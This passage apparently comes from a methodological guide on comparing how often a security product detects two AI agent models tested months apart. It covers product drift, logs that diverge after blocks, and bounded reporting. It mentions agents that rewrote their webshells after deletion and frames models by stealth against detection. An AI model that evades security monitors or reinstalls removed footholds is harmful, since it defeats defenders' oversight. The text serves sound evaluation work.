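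Rescoring fails when the product blocks actions, because agents respond to blocks. Liu and colleagues, for example, saw agents rewrite their webshells after they were deleted. If the March product had let the first webshell through, A's log would contain no rewritten version, and nobody could tell from the log whether the September product would have caught one. The log is valid only up to the first point where the two products would have acted differently. If the new rules would have blocked step 9, the testers can report that the run would have diverged there, but not how many of the later steps A would have completed. The same problem arises when the old product blocked an action that the new one would allow.

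Testers also can't query the supplier's servers in September for the cloud verdicts they would have returned in March. Testers who stored the March verdicts can reuse them for A's files, but not for B's, which didn't exist then. Sending A's files to the servers again in September may not reproduce the March verdicts, because the supplier may have added detections for them after the first test.

### When testers did none of this

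Many published comparisons will have tested the old model, A, only against the old product and the new model, B, only against the new one. If A is still available, the remedy is to run both models together against the current product, even though that is later than planned. A December comparison shouldn't reuse B's September result, because the product will have changed again.

If A is gone and there are no usable logs, the testers can report each result with its date, number of runs and product-state record. In the example, they could write that the product detected A in 14 of 20 runs in March and B in 12 of 20 in September, after updates of unknown effect. They couldn't conclude from this that B is harder to detect or that the product has got worse.

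The testers can also work out how much drift it would take to overturn a conclusion. A's September detection rate could be anything from 0% to 100%, so B could be anywhere from 40 points less detectable than A to 60 points more, even before allowing for chance. If the testers have grounds to believe drift was at most 20 points either way, the range narrows to between 30 points less and 10 points more, which still doesn't settle which model is stealthier. A measured gap of 60 points would easily settle it under the same assumption. The testers should state the assumption and their grounds for it next to the result.

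B's own result does not depend on that assumption. The September product detected B in 60% of runs, with a rough 95% interval of 39% to 81%, which is a fair estimate of B's detection rate for that version with those settings on that network.
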